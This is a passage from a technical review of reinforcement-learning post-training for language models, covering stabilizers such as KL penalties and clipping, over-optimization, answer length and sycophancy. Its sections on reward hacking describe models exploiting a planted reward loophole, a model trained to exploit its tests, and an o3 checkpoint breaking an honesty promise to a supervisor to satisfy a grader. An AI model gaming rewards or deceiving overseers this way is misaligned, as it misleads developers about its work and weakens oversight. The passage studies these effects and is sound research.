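**The KL penalty** limits how far the policy drifts from the reference model over a long run. Whether training needs it to stay stable depends on the setup. In *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026), Zhou, Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with GRPO, and training failed to converge when they removed every KL term. But DAPO, a GRPO variant that they ran without a KL penalty, reached about the same accuracy as GRPO with one. The penalty discourages any departure from the SFT model's habits. It slows the growth of padding, but if the SFT model already pads its answers, it also slows the shortening that a reward for brevity would produce. Letting the policy drift too far can also make its behavior worse. Janiak and colleagues' PPO model refused many more harmless requests once its KL divergence passed 6.

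**Ratio clipping** limits how far a token's probability can move from its value when the model wrote the answer. This matters most when developers split a batch into several updates, because the later updates use answers written by an earlier version of the model. Clipping limits the change in each batch but not the total change over training, so it can't stop a bad habit that spreads gradually. If the limit is 20% of a token's current probability, a token that starts at 1% can pass 50% after 22 batches. Clipping also favors common behavior over rare behavior. Under the same limit, a token at 50% can gain 10 percentage points in one batch, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. If the SFT model seldom admits that it doesn't know something, training may be slow to make such admissions common, even when the reward favors them.

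**Advantage normalization** puts rewards on a common scale. Subtracting the group's average makes updates less noisy, and dividing by the standard deviation keeps large reward scores from causing large updates. But the division discards information about how much better one answer was than another. Four answers with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 get advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, and so do four answers with scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03. Differences that small may reflect only length or tone, but after the division they count as much as real differences in quality.

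**Sequence-level weighting** treats an answer as a unit. GSPO, which members of the Qwen team introduced in 2025, computes one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its token ratios, and uses that ratio for clipping. This makes a few erratic tokens less likely to destabilize the run. Clipping then keeps or drops the whole answer, including any filler, whereas token-level clipping drops only the tokens whose ratios have moved too far.

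**Mismatch correction** adjusts for differences between the token probabilities computed by the sampling software and those computed by the training software. It multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the two probabilities. Without it, the updates are based on answers from, in effect, a slightly different model. The mismatch could also matter after release, because users get their answers from sampling software, not the training software.

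### The Qwen team's experiments

Zheng and colleagues explain several of these devices with one approximation. The reward belongs to a whole answer, while most methods compute updates token by token. If a slightly different model wrote the answer, the exact correction is the product of all its token ratios. With each ratio written as $1+\delta_t$, and every $\delta_t$ very small,

$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\;\approx\;1+\sum_t\delta_t.$$

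Under this condition, the token-by-token update closely matches the exact one, but the approximation quickly becomes inaccurate as the ratios move away from 1. For a 1,000-token answer in which every ratio is 1.001, the exact product is 2.7 and the approximation gives 2. If every ratio is 1.01, the exact product is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11. In practice some ratios are above 1 and others below, so the errors partly cancel, but answers in the Qwen experiments could be as long as 32,768 tokens.

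Each token's ratio has two sources of error. Let $\mu_{\text{old}}$ be the probability that the sampling software gave the token, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the probability that the training software computes for the same weights. Then

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}}=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}.$$

Mismatch correction accounts for the left-hand factor, which is the software mismatch. Clipping limits the right-hand factor, which measures how out of date the answer is.

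Both errors are worse in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny numerical difference can change which experts the router picks, which may change the token's probability a lot. Routing Replay prevents this by recording the router's choices and forcing the same choices during the update. The R2 version replays the choices made in the training software with the old weights, while the R3 version replays the choices made in the sampling software.

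The team tested these ideas on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. They trained it on 4,096 math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each update used 1,024 answers. To make the mismatch large, they ran the sampling software at lower numerical precision than the training software. They measured accuracy on 90 competition problems. The basic method corrected for the mismatch and had no KL penalty.

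| Answers used for updates | Variant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Basic method | Highest scores, steadiest training |
| Fresh | No mismatch correction | Rapid collapse, sharp drop in entropy |
| Fresh | Updates divided by answer length | Stable training, lower scores |
| Fresh | R3 added | No gain |
| Batch split into 2 or 4 updates | No clipping, or no Routing Replay | Early collapse |
| Batch split into 2 updates | Clipping with R2 or R3 | R2 better |
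| Batch split into 4 or 8 updates | Clipping with R2 or R3 | R3 better |

Stability has a practical benefit. Once the runs were stable, those with fresh answers and those with split batches reached similar peak scores. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, starting data distilled from three different teachers also led to similar final scores. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should worry less about the starting data and more about the reinforcement learning. That conclusion applies to math accuracy, and the experiment does not show whether the models also lost the habits of tone or candor they had picked up from their teachers.

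The run that divided updates by answer length, as GRPO does, never collapsed, but it optimized a slightly different objective from the intended one and ended with lower scores. So even with a reward that a program can check, a stable run may optimize the wrong objective.

Stable training may also require a lot of compute. In these experiments, each update took five to six GPU-hours, and the whole study took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours.

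### Over-optimization

For most assistants, the larger problem is that the reward is only a stand-in for what developers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the "proxy gap" as the difference between an answer's true value and its reward. Reward hacking occurs when training makes answers with a higher reward but a lower true value more likely. The paper's explanation is that a reward model compresses many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into one number, so very different answers can get the same score, and training favors whichever kind is easiest to produce. Its standard examples include flattery and padding.

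Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the work that shaped most later research on the subject. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves describe the gain in gold score:

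$$\text{best-of-}N:\ d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad \text{reinforcement learning}:\ d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. For best-of-$N$, the gain peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better results. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It kept the policy from moving as far but did not improve the answers at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

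DPO can also over-optimize, even though it has no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed this in a 2024 follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of several sizes with DPO, IPO and a related loss, and compared win rates at different KL divergences. Quality again rose and then fell, sometimes before the model had seen all the data once. The log-ratios in DPO's loss act as an implicit reward, and that reward can be wrong about answers outside the stored pairs. Tang and colleagues' curves fit the same pattern, falling at high KL divergence for both online and offline training, so over-optimization affects expensive methods as well as cheap ones.

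### Stable training on a flawed score

Stability describes how well training optimizes a score, not whether the score is right. Testing the difference directly requires a reward with a known flaw. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used one in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 24,000 math problems whose prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn the reward without solving the problem. They then measured the true reward on problems without the loophole.

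With ordinary reinforcement learning, the training reward reached nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps, but the true reward peaked at 0.505 and fell to zero by the end of the second pass through the data. Someone watching only the training reward would have thought the run had succeeded. The run's small KL penalty did not prevent this failure.

Deng and colleagues also tried two general-purpose stabilizers. Gradient regularization penalizes large gradients, and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights at which small changes increase the loss only slightly. Both slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

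| Method | Peak true reward | After 1 pass | After 2 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The method that worked, trusted-direction projection, begins with a short supervised run on clean data. Deng and colleagues find the main directions in which that run changes each weight matrix, and during reinforcement learning they keep only the part of each gradient along those directions. The rank is the number of directions they keep. They got the idea from comparing the main direction of change at steps 20 and 80. In a clean run, their similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In a hacking run,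 the average was roughly 0.2 lower, and in some layers the similarity fell below 0.1.

This is the best evidence that a form of stability can protect against a bad reward. But the successful method used clean examples of proper solutions, whereas gradient regularization and SAM only make training smoother, whatever the reward. The protection may also be temporary, since the versions with rank 5 and 10 prevented hacking only until about step 200. The study is preliminary and covers one small model with a planted loophole.

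The hacking run would not count as stable under Zheng and colleagues' definition, which requires benchmark scores to improve along with the reward. This requirement helps only if a developer has a benchmark for the behavior that is going wrong.

The GRPO run by Zhou and colleagues shows a similar gap between training and evaluation in less artificial conditions. It had the usual KL penalty, and its reward came from checking the final answer to each math problem. The table compares it with ERPO, their modified version of GRPO. Evaluation accuracy appears twice because they ran the sampling software in two configurations that split the model across GPUs differently.

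| Step | GRPO, training | GRPO, evaluation | ERPO, training | ERPO, evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 76.4 | 73.2 / 74.0 | 75.6 | 74.0 / 72.6 |
| 120 | 78.3 | 73.4 / 74.2 | 78.7 | 77.0 / 76.6 |
| 200 | 79.4 | 73.6 / 75.8 | 78.4 | 78.6 / 78.6 |
| 240 | 76.7 | 58.4 / 66.2 | 81.5 | 78.4 / 80.2 |

At step 200, GRPO had the higher training accuracy but was already behind on evaluation. Over the next 40 steps, its evaluation accuracy fell from about 75% to 58.4% in one configuration, while its training accuracy fell by less than three points.

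Zhou and colleagues call this reward hacking, but overfitting is at least as likely an explanation. The reward did check the answers, so this is not a clear case of a faulty score. By step 240 the model had practiced on each of the roughly 8,500 problems about 15 times. The sampling software also affected the measured score, since the same weights scored 7.8 points higher in the other configuration. The case shows that a worse model can have a high training score, even when the reward is accurate on the training problems.

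ERPO's success shows that a stabilizer's target can matter as much as its strength. The usual KL penalty restrains the model's answers. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the probabilities the model assigned to the questions were drifting much further, and ERPO penalizes that drift instead. It also gives more weight to questions that were typical under the original model. ERPO's performance also declined in runs of 1,000 steps, but much less than GRPO's.

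### Stabilizers that raised preference scores

Two other studies from 2026 offer more direct evidence that stabilizing can improve alignment, because they train on human preferences rather than math. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues argue that PPO's KL penalty and its clipping conflict. The penalty keeps the policy near the starting model $\pi_0$, and clipping keeps it near the current model $\pi_t$. These are the same model at first, but as training moves them apart, the range of answers that satisfies both limits shrinks.

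Their remedy penalizes the distance from both models, with weight $\alpha$ on the starting model and $1-\alpha$ on the current one. This has the same effect as penalizing the distance from a single blend of the two, proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$, which changes as the policy changes. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge, ordinary PPO beat the starting model 81% of the time. The dual penalty raised this win rate to 88% without clipping and 90% with it. In direct comparisons, these two dual-penalty models beat the ordinary PPO model about 59% and 60% of the time, respectively.

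The blended reference does not free the policy from its starting point. If every update reached its optimum and the reward stayed fixed, repeated updates would settle at

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha\beta}\Big),$$

which is the ordinary optimum with $\alpha\beta$ in place of $\beta$. The method thus mostly changes the route, while allowing more total movement than $\beta$ alone would suggest. He and colleagues do find a higher reward at the same KL divergence, so weaker restraint is not the whole explanation. However, this is the reward model's score, and Gao and colleagues had seen that score improve at a given distance with no gain in true quality. The judge's verdicts are better evidence, provided that the judge doesn't share the reward model's weaknesses.

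*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how training divides credit within an answer. Standard PPO uses one score for the whole answer, and several newer methods split that score among the tokens. Chen and colleagues consider single tokens too small a unit, because judges respond to features such as a false claim or an appropriate refusal, which usually take a sentence to express. Their method replaces each sentence with alternatives, measures how much the reward changes, and divides the score among the sentences accordingly. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

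The experiments used Gemma-2-9B, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. At aggressive settings, the version that divided credit only among tokens tended to become unstable early in training, while the version that divided it only among sentences stayed comparatively stable. Training was least volatile with the full method. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the full method won about 53% of comparisons with standard PPO, lost 36.5% and tied 10.5%. It also beat standard PPO when judged by a separate reward model, but by a smaller margin.

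The full method also ended with the highest reward and moved furthest from the reference model. The reward model was the same throughout, so the more stable method had optimized the same score further. In this case the judges liked the result. With a reward model that gave flattery higher scores, the same gain in stability would presumably produce more flattery. The main comparison does not report length or sycophancy separately, and the effect on padding is hard to guess. Assigning credit by sentence could give filler little reward, but the method also spreads credit across sentences so that no important sentence is neglected.

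### What longer online training can add

Stable methods allow longer reinforcement learning, and longer training may introduce new faults. For example, the model may learn to predict what its grader will reward and produce that, even when its users or developers want something else. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

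In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned each copy twice, on two sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. The researchers call a model reward-seeking if its behavior follows the grader's supposed preference in both cases.

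In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. The late copy of o3 broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that supposedly rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier copy broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the kind of grader described had much less influence. Across 14 coding evaluations, which covered matters as trivial as the style of quotation marks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average over the run, while the influence of other authorities changed little.

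The promise test compares only two points in training. Both versions of the early copy broke fewer promises than that copy had before the fine-tuning, which suggests that the documents made honesty more prominent in general. The difference between the two versions is therefore more informative than either rate. The late copy already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the fine-tuning did not cause its promise-breaking.

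Explicit training in cheating had a stronger effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that someone else had trained to exploit its tests. It shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The researchers also warn that ordinary alignment tests may miss the problem, because a model that behaves as graders prefer would probably do well on those tests too.

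The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports using the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and finding no increase in reward-seeking. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce one, or something unusual about o3's run may have caused the increase there. The difference is hard to explain because outsiders can examine Olmo's training in detail but not o3's.

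Two recent papers offer mathematical accounts of how training spreads traits that nobody chose to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, let $z$ be 1 for answers that have a trait and 0 for the rest, and let $w$ be the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability, with an average of 1. The share of answers with the trait then changes by

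$$\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{Cov}(w,z).$$

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers open with flattery, compared with 40% of the wrong ones. An update that makes each correct answer 10% more likely and each wrong one 10% less likely raises the share of flattering answers from 50% to 51%. If training continued until every answer was correct, and nothing else changed, the share would reach 60%. The reward is perfectly accurate, and flattery spreads only because it is more common among correct answers. Soubki and colleagues found that their equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models trained with GRPO.

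Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, describes a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. One such pressure may be the variety of the training tasks. A trick that exploits one coding test gets no reward on other tasks, but working out what the grader rewards can raise scores on all of them. In a toy model from the forum post *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety can make it dominant even if it is very rare initially. If this holds for large models, the long runs on varied tasks that stable methods allow would be especially likely to produce reward-seeking.

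The choice of what to reward still makes a large difference. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at ICML in 2026, placed models in four kinds of environment with loopholes, and the models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. By contrast, when OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, the models improved on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including some in areas the training had not covered. The improvement persisted when testers tried to provoke bad behavior.

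## Answer length

*Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the paper on the Tülu 2 models, reported that DPO training was stable even at 70 billion parameters and that it made the models' answers longer. This suggests that stable training makes models wordier, but the preference data could be the cause instead, because judges often prefer the longer of two answers.

Longer answers aren't necessarily padded. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared the Tülu 2 models with reference answers of similar length. This reduced DPO's gain in win rate from 8.3 points to 7.0 for the 70-billion-parameter model and from 4.7 to 3.2 for the 7-billion-parameter model, so length explained part of the improvement but not most of it.

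### Why DPO is sensitive to length

DPO scores an answer by its log-ratio, which is a sum over tokens. Suppose the chosen answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, the chosen answer gains 4 and the rejected one gains 1. The margin widens by 3, even though the model has learned nothing about why the judge preferred the chosen answer. If the lengths are reversed, lowering every token's log-probability by 0.01 widens the margin by the same amount. The sum therefore amplifies any length difference in the data, in either direction.

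DPO can make a model's answers much longer even when the preferred answers in its training data are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers were on average 5% longer than the rejected ones in the dialogue data and 8% longer in the summaries. The DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller $\beta$ made them even longer.

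This bias is hard to see in the training data. DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in that data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers that the trained models wrote. The bias also appeared early in training. On the dialogue data, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate, judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept growing.

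### Length penalties and length normalization

Park and colleagues subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward and repeat the derivation of DPO. With $h$ for an answer's log-ratio, as before, the loss for one pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w-h_l)+\alpha\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big).$$

At $\alpha=0.01$, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a margin of 1, so the pair's weight in the first update is 0.27 instead of 0.50. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the judge preferred the shorter answer.

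At a given $\beta$, the penalty made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate. Its main benefit was allowing a smaller $\beta$. Penalized models with a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as short as ordinary DPO models did at $\beta=0.5$, but their win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries. They had also moved further from the SFT model, so the penalty seems to have let training change qualities other than length.

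Length normalization instead divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens:

$$-\log\sigma\!\Big(\beta\,\Big(\frac{h_w}{|y_w|}-\frac{h_l}{|y_l|}\Big)\Big).$$

A gain of 0.01 per token now counts as 0.01 whether the answer has 100 tokens or 400. Because the averages are much smaller than the sums, $\beta$ has to be larger. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) multiplies the ordinary $\beta$ by a typical answer length, which turns 0.05 into 5 for 100-token answers. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a $\beta$ of 5 for OLMo 2.

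SimPO also averages over tokens. *SimPO* (2024) reports that without the averaging, the model's likelihoods rose strongly with length, and it learned poorly from pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred.

Length normalization can also improve quality. *Tulu 3* (2024) tried DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO, and only length-normalized DPO beat the starting checkpoint overall. In *FuseChat-3.0* (2025), a Llama 3.1 8B model averaged 47.3 with length-normalized DPO and 46.2 with standard DPO, with the largest gains in math and coding. *AlphaDPO* (2024) describes length normalization as a stability technique, so a method that stabilizes training can also reduce verbosity.

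Getting shorter answers from length-normalized DPO takes more tuning. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) found that models trained with length-normalized DPO gave shorter answers than models trained with DPO at the best settings, but this advantage faded as the comparison included worse settings.

More recent measurements suggest that DPO does not always lengthen answers. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) trained two starting models, one taken directly after SFT and one already tuned as an assistant, and tested them on ArenaHard. CPO, like SimPO, has no reference model.

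| Method | Tokens, from SFT model | Win rate | Tokens, from assistant | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,254 | 9.9 | 580 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 921 | 38.5 | 533 | 54.0 |
| DPO with length penalty | 731 | 28.7 | 524 | 55.0 |
| SimPO | 796 | 47.0 | 505 | 54.9 |
| KTO | 516 | 18.3 | 535 | 49.0 |
| CPO | 1,588 | 36.0 | 631 | 52.1 |

DPO shortened the answers of both models. Answer length still depended on the loss function, since CPO's answers were three times as long as KTO's when training began from the SFT model. The length penalty lowered the win rate by almost 10 points when training began from the SFT model, but did not lower it when training began from the assistant.

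DPO can also make answers too short when its training data favor short ones. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) taught a model new facts using training pairs in which the chosen answers were short and formulaic and the rejected ones were long. The model's answers to test questions averaged 28 words before DPO and 15 after. IPO and KTO cut the average to 2 words, leaving only the bare answer. SamPO, a DPO variant that *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) introduced to reduce the influence of length, also cut it to 2.

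The paper's own correction for style went too far and made answers too long. They averaged 200 words at the best checkpoint and 382 at the last. Between 3% and 14% were longer than 1,000 words, and in a sample of these, each answer was almost entirely one or two sentences repeated.

### PPO and its reward models

PPO can lengthen answers just as much. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B models on three sets of preferences. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 for general questions, from 203 to 257 for technical questions, and from 59 to 94 for dialogue.

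One study measured how much of the reward gain came from length by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after PPO within each bin. Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain remained for general questions, 53% for technical questions and 27% for dialogue. The technical answers were already close to the length limit before PPO, which may explain why length contributed less there.

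They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{|y|}{L}-1\right|,$$

where $L$ is a target length. The resulting models beat the SFT model in 56%, 59% and 64% of simulated comparisons on the three tasks. With a real reward model, PPO's figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

The judge's bias toward long answers cannot fully explain this. The longest of eight SFT answers won only 48%, 57% and 52% of comparisons on the three tasks, even though these answers were longer than the length-trained models' answers on two of them. Removing the KL penalty lowered the length-trained models' win rates to 53%, 58% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevented repetitive filler, so the models had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

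PPO's remedies had a direct cost in stability. One adds a length penalty to the reward,

$$R'=R+\Big(1-\frac{|y|}{N}\Big)s,$$

where $N$ is a maximum length and $s$ is the recent standard deviation of the rewards. It worked only on dialogue, where it cut answers from 94 tokens to 72 but won just 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On the other two tasks the reward never rose. Leaving long answers out of the updates also failed on two of the three tasks. A stronger KL penalty trained successfully and nearly halved the answers to general questions, to 120 tokens, but won only 45% of comparisons.

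Changing the data worked better in one case. Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On technical questions, PPO then wrote shorter answers than the SFT model (148 tokens against 203) and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On general questions, however, the reward model trained on balanced data was barely more accurate than chance, and on dialogue its scores correlated with length almost as strongly as before (0.62 against 0.67). Imbalanced data is therefore not the only cause of the correlation. Length is easy to learn, and a reward model may rely on it when it has trouble judging quality.

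Newer reward models can have the opposite bias, at least in math. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, both when the correct answer is concise and when it is wordy. The table gives their accuracy on grade-school problems, before and after a correction for length.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | After correction | Wordy correct answer | After correction |
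|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, an older model | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |

The correction removed most of the newer models' bias with almost no loss in performance. It left the DeBERTa model near chance in both cases, which suggests that this model had relied on length for most of its apparent skill. A PPO run against one of the newer models might well shorten math answers, but ordinary conversation could be different. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the chosen answers in its unfiltered preference data still tend to be longer, and in Lanchantin and colleagues' online experiments, answers grew longer when a reward model scored them.

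### The length term in GRPO

GRPO has a length bias in its formula, which can affect answers even when the reward is accurate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced it to the way GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers. Without clipping, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\rho_{i,t}.$$

Dividing by $|y_i|$ gives a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens a tenth of the per-token penalty of a wrong answer of 100 tokens, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Short correct answers get a larger boost per token than long correct ones.

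Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes this division and the one by the standard deviation:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\big(r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\big)\sum_{t}\rho_{i,t}.$$

When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on math problems with GRPO, its answers kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Training with Dr. GRPO, a modified version, limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. Some of the growth that researchers had attributed to better reasoning was probably a side effect of GRPO's formula.

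Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, although PPO's own objective does not include it. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and averaging improves numerical stability. If so, a practice that harmlessly stabilized pretraining became a source of verbosity in the methods that use more compute.

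The effect can be small at first. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 tokens to 295 and left correct ones at 212. The effect also doesn't require reinforcement learning. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on both correct and wrong answers produced longer outputs than fine-tuning on correct ones alone.

GSPO, which generally trains more steadily than GRPO, can shorten answers instead. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a Qwen2.5 model that handles text and images, changing only the loss. Answers grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO. GSPO keeps the division by length but clips whole answers, and with the usual uneven clipping limits it discards more wrong answers than correct ones. The remaining updates come mainly from correct answers, and among those the formula favors shorter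 ones. Adding harder math problems made answers grow under GSPO too.

Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's term by its length, which cancels the division. On text-only models it made answers longer and more accurate:

| Model | Tokens, GSPO | Tokens, LUSPO | Accuracy, GSPO | Accuracy, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,611 | 3,940 | 37.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,757 | 11,014 | 68.0 | 80.0 |

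The accuracy figures are averages over four math tests for the smaller model and two for the larger one. GSPO's answers were apparently too short here, because the models were leaving out useful reasoning.

To prevent extremely long answers, Liu, Yin and colleagues added a penalty to the reward that applies only near the maximum length $L_{\max}$:

$$R_{\text{long}}(y)=\min\!\Big(0,\ 0.3\times\frac{L_{\max}-L_{\text{buffer}}-|y|}{L_{\text{buffer}}}\Big).$$

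With a limit of 32,768 tokens and a buffer of 4,096, the length penalty starts at 28,672 tokens and rises to 0.3 at the limit, while a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Shorter answers are not penalized, so the penalty would not discourage padding in a reply of a few hundred words.

Length alone is a poor measure of verbosity in reasoning models, because longer answers are only sometimes more accurate. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that DAPO, which weights all tokens equally, produced longer answers than GRPO, but not necessarily more accurate ones. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), GRPO lengthened answers by more than 10% and raised accuracy by 2.1 points, while SFT shortened them and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

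### A cheap and an expensive method on the same reward

The most direct recent comparison is Zhu, Cahn and colleagues' *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026). They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for a mental health chatbot, using a reward that combined 26 predicted user behaviors, such as agreeing, gaining an insight or returning later. For the offline methods, they used the reward to pick the best and worst of the model's own replies. GRPO optimized the same reward directly on the same prompts.

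GRPO increased the average reply from 116 words to 253, even though the run used the Dr. GRPO objective and a KL penalty. The additions were mostly closing phrases, unprompted safety resources and repeated questions. In one simulated conversation, the user twice asked for shorter replies. The model agreed, but its two messages totaled 601 words, and the user then left to try another chatbot.

LD-DPO, a variant of DPO that gives less weight to the verbose part of an answer, did better than GRPO with less compute. It took 12.6 GPU-hours, compared with about 209 for GRPO on newer hardware, and raised the predicted share of returning users by 7.7 points, slightly more than GRPO's 7.4. Complaints from simulated users fell slightly with DPO and LD-DPO and rose with GRPO. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, because the offline methods (DPO and LD-DPO) could learn only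 from replies the original model had written, while GRPO could produce new kinds of text that the reward overrated.

Training with little compute did not guarantee good replies, however. IPO used the same pairs and the same amount of training as DPO, but about 70% of the words it produced were "later". Its predicted gain in returning users was still 7.0 points, so anyone checking only that score would have missed the failure. The study covers one unusual kind of conversation, and the GRPO run trained fewer added weights than the offline runs. Still, its results reverse the pattern Janiak and colleagues found, in which DPO was wordier than PPO.

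Even SFT can make a model wordy if the training examples are wordy. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that adding more long reasoning traces to the SFT data improved science and math scores but also made the chat model produce internal monologues and backtrack excessively.

Shorter answers may make later training more stable. *Olmo 3* controlled length during DPO, which made answers much shorter and lowered benchmark scores at that stage. Reinforcement learning starting from this model then progressed more reliably, and the final model performed better than one trained without length control.

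## Agreement with the user

Judges who compare two answers may prefer the more agreeable one, just as they may prefer the longer one. A model that learns this preference may give wrong answers when it could have given right ones, either by endorsing a user's false claim or by dropping a correct answer when the user objects.

### How optimization increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. They start from the optimal policy that PPO and DPO share, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$. For a prompt that contains a false claim, let $A(y)$ be 1 if an answer endorses the claim and 0 if it corrects the user. The share of endorsing answers then changes by

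$$\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\Big(A(y),\ e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\Big).$$

This is the Price equation again, applied to all of training instead of one update. Sycophancy rises when agreement with the user is positively correlated with reward among the reference model's answers.

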